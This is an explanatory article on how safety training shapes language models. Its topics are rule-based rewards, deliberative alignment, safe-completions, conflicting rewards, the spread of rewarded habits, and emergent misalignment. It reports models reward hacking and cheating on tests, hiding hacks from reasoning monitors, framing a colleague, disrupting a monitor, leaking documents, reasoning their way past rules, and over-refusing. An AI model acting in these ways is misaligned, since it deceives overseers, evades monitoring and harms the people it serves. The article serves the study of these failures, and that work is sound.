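Suppose a forum moderator pastes an abusive message and asks whether it counts as hate speech. The policy should answer, because classifying hateful text is allowed, but it should not write new hateful text. The table uses class weights that Mu and colleagues chose by hand for one test. The helpfulness scores are invented, and the grader is assumed to be certain of each class.

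| Answer | Helpfulness score | Class weight | Total | Total with weights ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies the message and explains why | 1.0 | 1 | 2.00 | 11.0 |
| Classifies it but scolds the moderator for asking | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.93 | 3.9 |
| Refuses | 0.1 | −1/3 | −0.23 | −3.2 |
| Classifies it and adds new abusive messages as examples | 1.3 | −1 | 0.30 | −8.7 |

The helpfulness model alone would score the last, unsafe answer highest because it offers the most help. The rules penalise both that answer and the refusal. With the smaller weights, the unsafe answer still scores higher than the refusal because its helpfulness offsets part of the penalty.

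Mu and colleagues therefore usually fitted the weights to data. They generated four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and penalised the formula whenever a better answer did not score at least one point higher than a worse one. In the example, the smaller weights score the refusal 0.53 points below the unsafe answer, so the penalty is 1.53. Hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones, though they could also make the policy safer.

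| Training | Avoids unsafe content, human graders (%) | Answers harmless requests, human graders (%) | Safe on 790 unsafe requests, Llama Guard 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 85.7 |
| Human safety judgements | 100.0 | 84.7 | 98.8 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.2 |

Training with the rules allowed slightly more unsafe content than training on human judgements but prevented most of the over-refusal. The paper's headline figure, an F1 score combining the first two columns, is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for human judgements. Training for helpfulness alone scores 95.8, so the separate columns are more informative than the F1 score.

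The first version of the human-data policy refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its data included a refusal marked as bad, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set. The researchers added refusals marked as bad to the data by hand, and the table shows the corrected version.

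### Teaching the policy its own rules

In both methods, the policy learns the rules only indirectly, through scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the policy the text of the rules. A model trained only for helpfulness first answers prompts that include the relevant safety specification. The model is then trained to reproduce its reasoning and answers with the specification removed from the prompts, so it has to recall the rules from memory. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the specification supplies the reward. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted more attempts to get around its rules than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

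### What the laboratories say they use now

Deliberative alignment is still in use. In its description of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model for classifying content, OpenAI says that its main reasoning models now learn its safety policies directly in this way. The reward has changed, however. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the version used for GPT-5:

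$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is a safety score from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. Earlier training rewarded the policy for correctly deciding whether to refuse, which made the outcome depend on how a request was worded. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously. The new reward scores the answer instead. A refusal can earn a good helpfulness score if it includes a reason and offers a safe alternative.

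Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation, as it could if the scores were added. The moderator's unsafe answer would earn 0, and a bare refusal would earn very little. Helpfulness can still make up for a mild violation. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety earns 0.54, more than a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5. This might help explain why, in a controlled comparison, the new reward made the policy slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

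In that comparison, reviewers outside OpenAI rated 90% of answers safe with the new reward and 87% with refusal training. They found the answer from the model trained with the new reward more helpful in 53% of pairs, and the answer from the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology questions, 14.7% could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, though those two models differ in much more than their safety reward.

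Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2026, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites recent research from both companies. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the effects of training on documents about a constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. OpenAI had found in March that some effects of similar training disappeared when a model was later trained for capabilities. Neither kind of later training deliberately rewarded the model for breaking its rules.

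### Training a character, then rewarding the opposite

Khursheed and colleagues tested that case with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. They included the last two as markers because the original model had neither preference, so any change would be easy to measure.

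The constitution had three versions. One gave no reasons for the rules, one said that they applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four from loyalty to America. For each version, the researchers trained a model in three stages:

1. It learned to predict about 25 million tokens of invented documents describing an assistant that follows the rules.
2. It imitated answers that the original model had written with the constitution in view.
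3. It trained for 60 steps with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each answer with the constitution and gave 1 if the answer was helpful and broke no rule, and 0 otherwise.

The judge scored openly declining a dangerous request as helpful, so a refusal could earn full reward only if it was justified. The judge's input did not include the model's reasoning.

The training worked on most measures. The models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. They also exploited the grading in fewer single-turn tasks whose instructions revealed a way to do so. But in a test where the model handles a company's email, two of the three trained models took harmful actions more often than the original model (9.6% and 6.5% of the time, against 2.4%). Nearly all of these actions were leaks of confidential documents.

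The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the harm rule when a request was reworded in a particular style. Harmful requests appeared in both plain and reworded form. The policy earned reward for fully answering the reworded ones and lost reward for answering the plain ones. The other prompts were ordinary or borderline requests, scored either for helpfulness or by the constitution judge. The table shows how often the policy gave seriously harmful answers to 313 new requests in the reworded style. Ranges cover the different constitutions and starting points.

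| Starting model | Reward on the other prompts | Before (%) | After 60 steps (%) | After 120 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Helpfulness | 8 | 82 | 92 |
| Original | Constitution | 8 | 67 | – |
| Character-trained | Helpfulness | 0–1.4 | 51–71 | 85–91 |
| Character-trained | Constitution | 0–1.4 | 16–32 | 57–73 |

Character training only slowed the change. The harm rule seems to have contributed nothing, because a model trained on a constitution without it reached 58.7% after 60 steps, about the same as the others. The rule covered this exact situation, stating that "a harmful request stays harmful however it is phrased".

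### How the models justified harmful answers

By the end of this training, the character-trained models still retained their rules, but for 92% of their harmful answers, the preceding reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The paper's title comes from a case in which the model described a homemade blade as "just a small weapon". In other cases, the justification was that a crime was non-violent or that the user had asked only for an analysis. The original model often treated the request as an ordinary problem and gave no justification.

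The constitution prohibits "serious harm", which leaves room to argue about what counts as serious. But the reward probably matters more than the wording. The judge saw only the final answer, so any reasoning that led to a full answer earned reward. A model that had learned to check its rules could keep checking them and still earn reward, as long as it concluded that they did not apply.

Including the full text of their constitution in the models' instructions lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 runs tested, but most of the increase from training remained.

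The researchers suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's rules may have contributed to recent incidents. In one, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's servers even though they noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope. In another, a Claude model kept attacking real targets after reasoning that they were simulated. The experiment shows that such rewards can produce this kind of reasoning, but not that they did so in these cases.

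### Which changes to the reward helped

Combining character training with the constitution judge on the other prompts helped most. After 60 steps, character training alone had lowered the rate of harmful answers by 11 to 31 points and the judge alone by 15, while the two together had lowered it by 50 to 66. But the rate was still rising at 120 steps. One would expect this from GRPO because it compares only answers to the same prompt. The judge never scored answers to the reworded harmful requests, so harmful answers to those requests kept their full advantage. Rewards on other prompts could affect these answers only indirectly, through the shared weights.

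Results were mixed when the judge scored only plain prompts. The model whose rules were simply assigned reached 25–31%, about the same as when the judge scored both kinds, but the other two reached 45–65%, little better than with no judge. Replacing some ordinary prompts with questions about the constitution did not help further. When the researchers replaced the reworded harmful requests with harmless ones, the rate rose only to about the original model's 8%. Removing the conflicting reward therefore worked far better than adding a good one elsewhere.

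A second experiment rewarded cheating in programming tasks, where a policy could pass the tests without solving the problem. On new tasks that could be passed only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, at rates of 52% and 13%, but repeat runs varied too much to show a real difference between their constitutions. About a quarter of the training text came from extra questions scored by the constitution judge, and some of these were about not gaming a metric. The extra questions did not reduce cheating in code, perhaps because they were single-turn conversations and the programming tasks took many steps.

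The extra questions did reduce cheating outside programming. On the single-turn tasks with exploitable grading, the models cheated 24% and 26% of the time, compared with 37% when the extra material was ordinary chat.

LLM monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks on one of the two programming tests, mostly because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. On the 70 tasks where every model cheated, the monitors caught about the same share for each.

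### How much of the character survived

The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived both kinds of training. The preference for America often weakened, even when nothing in the reward opposed it, so the conflicting reward was not the only cause. After training that rewarded cheating in code, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on the single-turn tasks.

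The results for honesty were less clear. After training on harmful requests, the original model lied more under pressure, while the character-trained models hardly changed. After training on cheating, one character-trained model's rate of lying rose from 18.6% to 29.4%. Ordinary programming training also raised it, to 25.2%.

The behaviour that survived was therefore mostly behaviour that the new reward did not target. The experiment used one fairly small model and trained each character only once. The trigger appeared in half of the prompts, so rule-breaking was rewarded much more consistently than it probably would be by an accidental flaw. The collapse may not happen at the same speed in real training, but character training failed to prevent it here, so it would be risky to rely on such training to make up for a bad reward.

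### Explicit rules or broad principles

Explicit rules make a reward easier to inspect and correct. With Mu and colleagues' method, a developer can see which proposition lowered a score, rewrite it, and fit new weights in a few minutes on a laptop. The team needed only 518 human-labelled answers. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data made the policy safer and reduced over-refusal by 10%. Human judgements are slower to repair because a fault may appear only after a full training run, as with the policy that refused everything. But inspection is useful only if the grader is reliable. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

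The main weakness of explicit rules is that nobody can list every kind of bad behaviour in advance. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested the opposite extreme, a constitution that amounts to "do what's best for humanity". The reward model trained on it rejected statements of a desire for power or survival almost as well as one trained on rules against those traits. It also recognised ordinary harmful answers better than a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. A policy trained with this reward model was almost as harmless as one trained on specific rules.

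This is good evidence that a broad principle can cover cases nobody listed, but the tests of unwanted traits measured models' answers to multiple-choice questions, not their behaviour. Only the largest models generalised well from the single principle. Kundu and colleagues also found that detailed rules gave finer control over particular harms, and warn that a short principle leaves important moral questions to a model whose judgement people cannot inspect.

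Explicit rules can also be updated to cover new attacks, but only once someone has examples of them. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own guideline from a few examples, then revised it using the harmful requests it had missed and the harmless ones it had wrongly refused. On one set of disguised requests, an 8-billion-parameter model handled 49% of the harmful ones safely without guidance, 84% with a fixed policy based on OpenAI's usage rules, and 96% with its own guideline. It answered about 96% of the harmless ones in each case. A 4-billion-parameter model did better with the fixed policy, partly because under its own guideline a fictional setting counted as a reason to answer.

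Many constitutions combine the two approaches, stating rules and explaining the values behind them. Khursheed and colleagues cite *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), which found that such explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules. In their own experiment, the explanations made little difference, and all three versions of the constitution led to the same kind of motivated reasoning. But all three contained the same explicit rules, and the only value any of them offered was loyalty to America, an unusual reason for refusing to help with a crime. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well a model would follow a broad moral principle when the reward conflicts with it.

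## When rewarded behaviour spreads

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how rewarded behaviour can spread to prompts where no reward applied. The company had rewarded one chat personality for playful language, and its models began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. This was mostly a nuisance, but in a more serious case, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. In a training run at Google, pressure on a model's written reasoning made it mention its shortcuts less often.

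### How OpenAI found the cause

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

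Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) instructed the model to be a playful mentor who avoids self-seriousness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On those figures, the average Nerdy response mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality.

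The prompt could explain the clustering, but not why the word became more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

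That percentage is a share of datasets, and OpenAI does not report how large the preference was. Even a slight preference may have been enough. If OpenAI used GRPO, which the company doesn't say, dividing by the standard deviation could have magnified it. Other differences between the answers would have diluted its effect, but it would still have pushed training in the same direction on most tasks.

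### Two ways out of the personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To test whether the habit was transferring to responses without that prompt, OpenAI tracked creature words during training in both conditions. Their use increased by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt.

Training that made the word more likely everywhere should produce a roughly equal relative increase. A language model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Raising the score of a rare token by 1.6 makes it about five times as common in any context. If "goblin" appeared in one Nerdy answer in 100 and one other answer in 7,800, the new rates would be about one in 20 and one in 1,600. The word would have become more common in every kind of conversation, but the habit would still look like a quirk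 of one personality. This is only a possible mechanism, because OpenAI published no analysis of the model's internals.

Rewarded behaviour can also spread through training data. OpenAI reuses some answers that its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of the highly rewarded answers mention goblins, the next model learns the habit by imitation and then writes more such answers itself. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also revealed other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

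Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that leading models pick up accidental patterns from the separate datasets used to fine-tune them. For example, a model may reject a true fact because the question has a particular format. They also built a tool that traces such failures to specific data.

For the goblins, the evidence for transfer is stronger than the evidence for spread through the training data. The parallel increase directly shows the habit growing where no reward applied, whereas finding the words in the data does not show how much those examples contributed. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which is what we would expect if the habit spread through the data. But its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI does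 not report either of the training runs needed to separate the two routes, one with the reward removed and the old data kept, and the other with the reward kept and the old data removed.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that most strongly triggered the habit, but did not change the model's weights. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out data containing their names.

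These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction for that product. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans talk of six named creatures and all other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction.

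### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

A more worrying kind of spread is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour goes on to behave badly in other ways. In the original example, from 2025, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. Models that learned to cheat in the company's programming environments also misbehaved on tests unrelated to programming.

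Outsiders could not examine Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The policy had to solve programming problems that an automatic test suite checked, and the researchers left three ways to cheat:

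- return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer
- end the program early with the code that signals success
- add a configuration file that changes how the tests run

Reinforcement learning can reward a cheat only if the model tries it, so each model first received information about the cheats. In one version, the prompt described them and included an instruction not to use them. In the other, the model trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the cheats, then went through ordinary instruction tuning, and the prompt contained no hints. Reinforcement learning then used DAPO, with a reward of 4 for passing the tests and 1 for the required format.

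The models then took six tests of misconduct, including one of whether a model would frame a colleague and one of whether it would disrupt a monitor. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers under strict rules, because the original graders had sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misconduct. The table shows some of the most misaligned models from the prompted version and every model that learned to cheat in the document version.

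| Model | How it knew of the cheats | Average of six tests (%) | Disrupts monitor (%) | Frames colleague (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0 | 1 | 18 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4 | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt | 4.1 | 18 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3 | 9 | 25 |
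| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

Cheating was easy to produce, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, one of the six tests accounted for 84% of the total misconduct score, and two contributed nothing. Two runs with identical settings differed by 26 points on framing a colleague. The two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from documents alone. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, every model learned to cheat, but GPT-OSS-120B's misconduct score fell.

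Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the cheats disabled, which separates the effect of rewarded cheating from that of reinforcement learning in general. Olmo 32B with documents scored significantly higher than this baseline. Olmo 7B also had higher scores, but the result was less clear because its baseline had drifted towards misconduct too.

The documents alone significantly raised the misconduct scores of two of the four models, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this effect. Part of the scores in the lower half of the table may therefore come from the documents' content about cheating.

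### Remedies that can hide the problem

One remedy is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable. A model that cheats with permission should be less likely to learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. Anthropic has used this method in training its production models. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on Olmo 7B, ranging from a request to cheat to a warning that cheating is misaligned. The model learned to cheat with all of them, and fastest when asked to. But it framed a colleague and disrupted the monitor most often with the inoculation prompts, the opposite of the intended effect. This may be chance, since there was only one run per prompt.

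*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether synthetic documents could inoculate a model in place of a prompt, and found that they did not. Its statistics are firmer because it treats each training run as one observation. The document-trained models differed from the prompt-inoculated ones with p = 0.008. That is the smallest value possible with four or five runs per condition, and it occurs only when the two groups' scores do not overlap.

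A remedy that passes the usual tests may still leave the problem in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

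| Model | Up to 90% insecure code, no instruction (%) | 20% insecure code, with instruction (%) | 90% insecure code, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Without the formatting instruction, a model trained on 90% insecure code looked almost as safe as an ordinary one. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the training data closely enough to bring the misconduct back. In another experiment, the bad examples were recipes that put poison in fish dishes. When these made up a fifth of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

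Further training on good behaviour had the same limit. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt had features of code. Anthropic had also found that a model still misbehaved in some contexts after RLHF. With inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt itself triggered misbehaviour, as did similar prompts with the opposite meaning.

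All of Dubiński's experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they may overstate the problem for reinforcement learning. Inoculation left less hidden misconduct when the model trained on its own answers, as a policy does in reinforcement learning, or on examples that included reasoning. The remedies lowered the rate of misconduct even when a trigger was present, so they are still worth using. To check whether they worked, a developer has to test with prompts that resemble those on which the model learned to misbehave.

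### Pressure on the written reasoning

Training can also act directly on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But solution features that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

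If those features roughly track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though hacking increased.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the likely incentive. Suppose that a successful shortcut receives a reward of 1, mentioning it reduces the reward by 0.5, and an honest attempt receives 0.4 on average because it often fails. The policy gets the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A larger penalty for mentioning the shortcut would not change this, because the penalty does not apply to shortcuts that go unmentioned.

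Models can also hack without mentioning it in their reasoning when they aren't penalised for mentioning it. In two comparisons by Golechha and colleagues, Olmo models trained with a KL coefficient of 0.02 were more likely to reason about solving the problem honestly and then cheat anyway than models trained without the KL penalty. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to that of the original model, which rarely discussed cheating. Google's result therefore depends on its control, a comparable run in which the reward was computed without the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning reduced mentions of hacking in the other run, although this is a single comparison.

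### Telling a habit from a change in conduct

In each of these cases, training acted on something that only correlates with what matters. Creature words correlate with a playful style, passing tests with correct programs, and talk of shortcuts with taking them.

How often a behaviour appears is a poor guide to how serious it is. The goblins reached far more conversations than a model that frames a colleague in a laboratory test. It matters more whether the policy has started to do different things. A goblin in an answer about tax is the same figure of speech in a new place, and deleting it leaves the answer just as good. No reward in the programming tasks favoured framing a colleague, so a policy that does so has learned something broader than three ways to pass a test. Google's model changed more narrowly, on the tasks it was training on, but the change made its other faults harder to find.

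By this standard, the open models' conduct changed only partly. If cheating had given them a generally bad character, misconduct should have risen on most of the six tests, but it rose mainly on two. The goblins look harmless partly because OpenAI's published figures count only words and do not measure whether rewarding the Nerdy style also made the model, say, more flattering or less careful with facts. Finding that out would take a comparison like the one Golechha and colleagues made, with a second model trained in the same way but without the suspect reward, and a range of tests unrelated to that reward.
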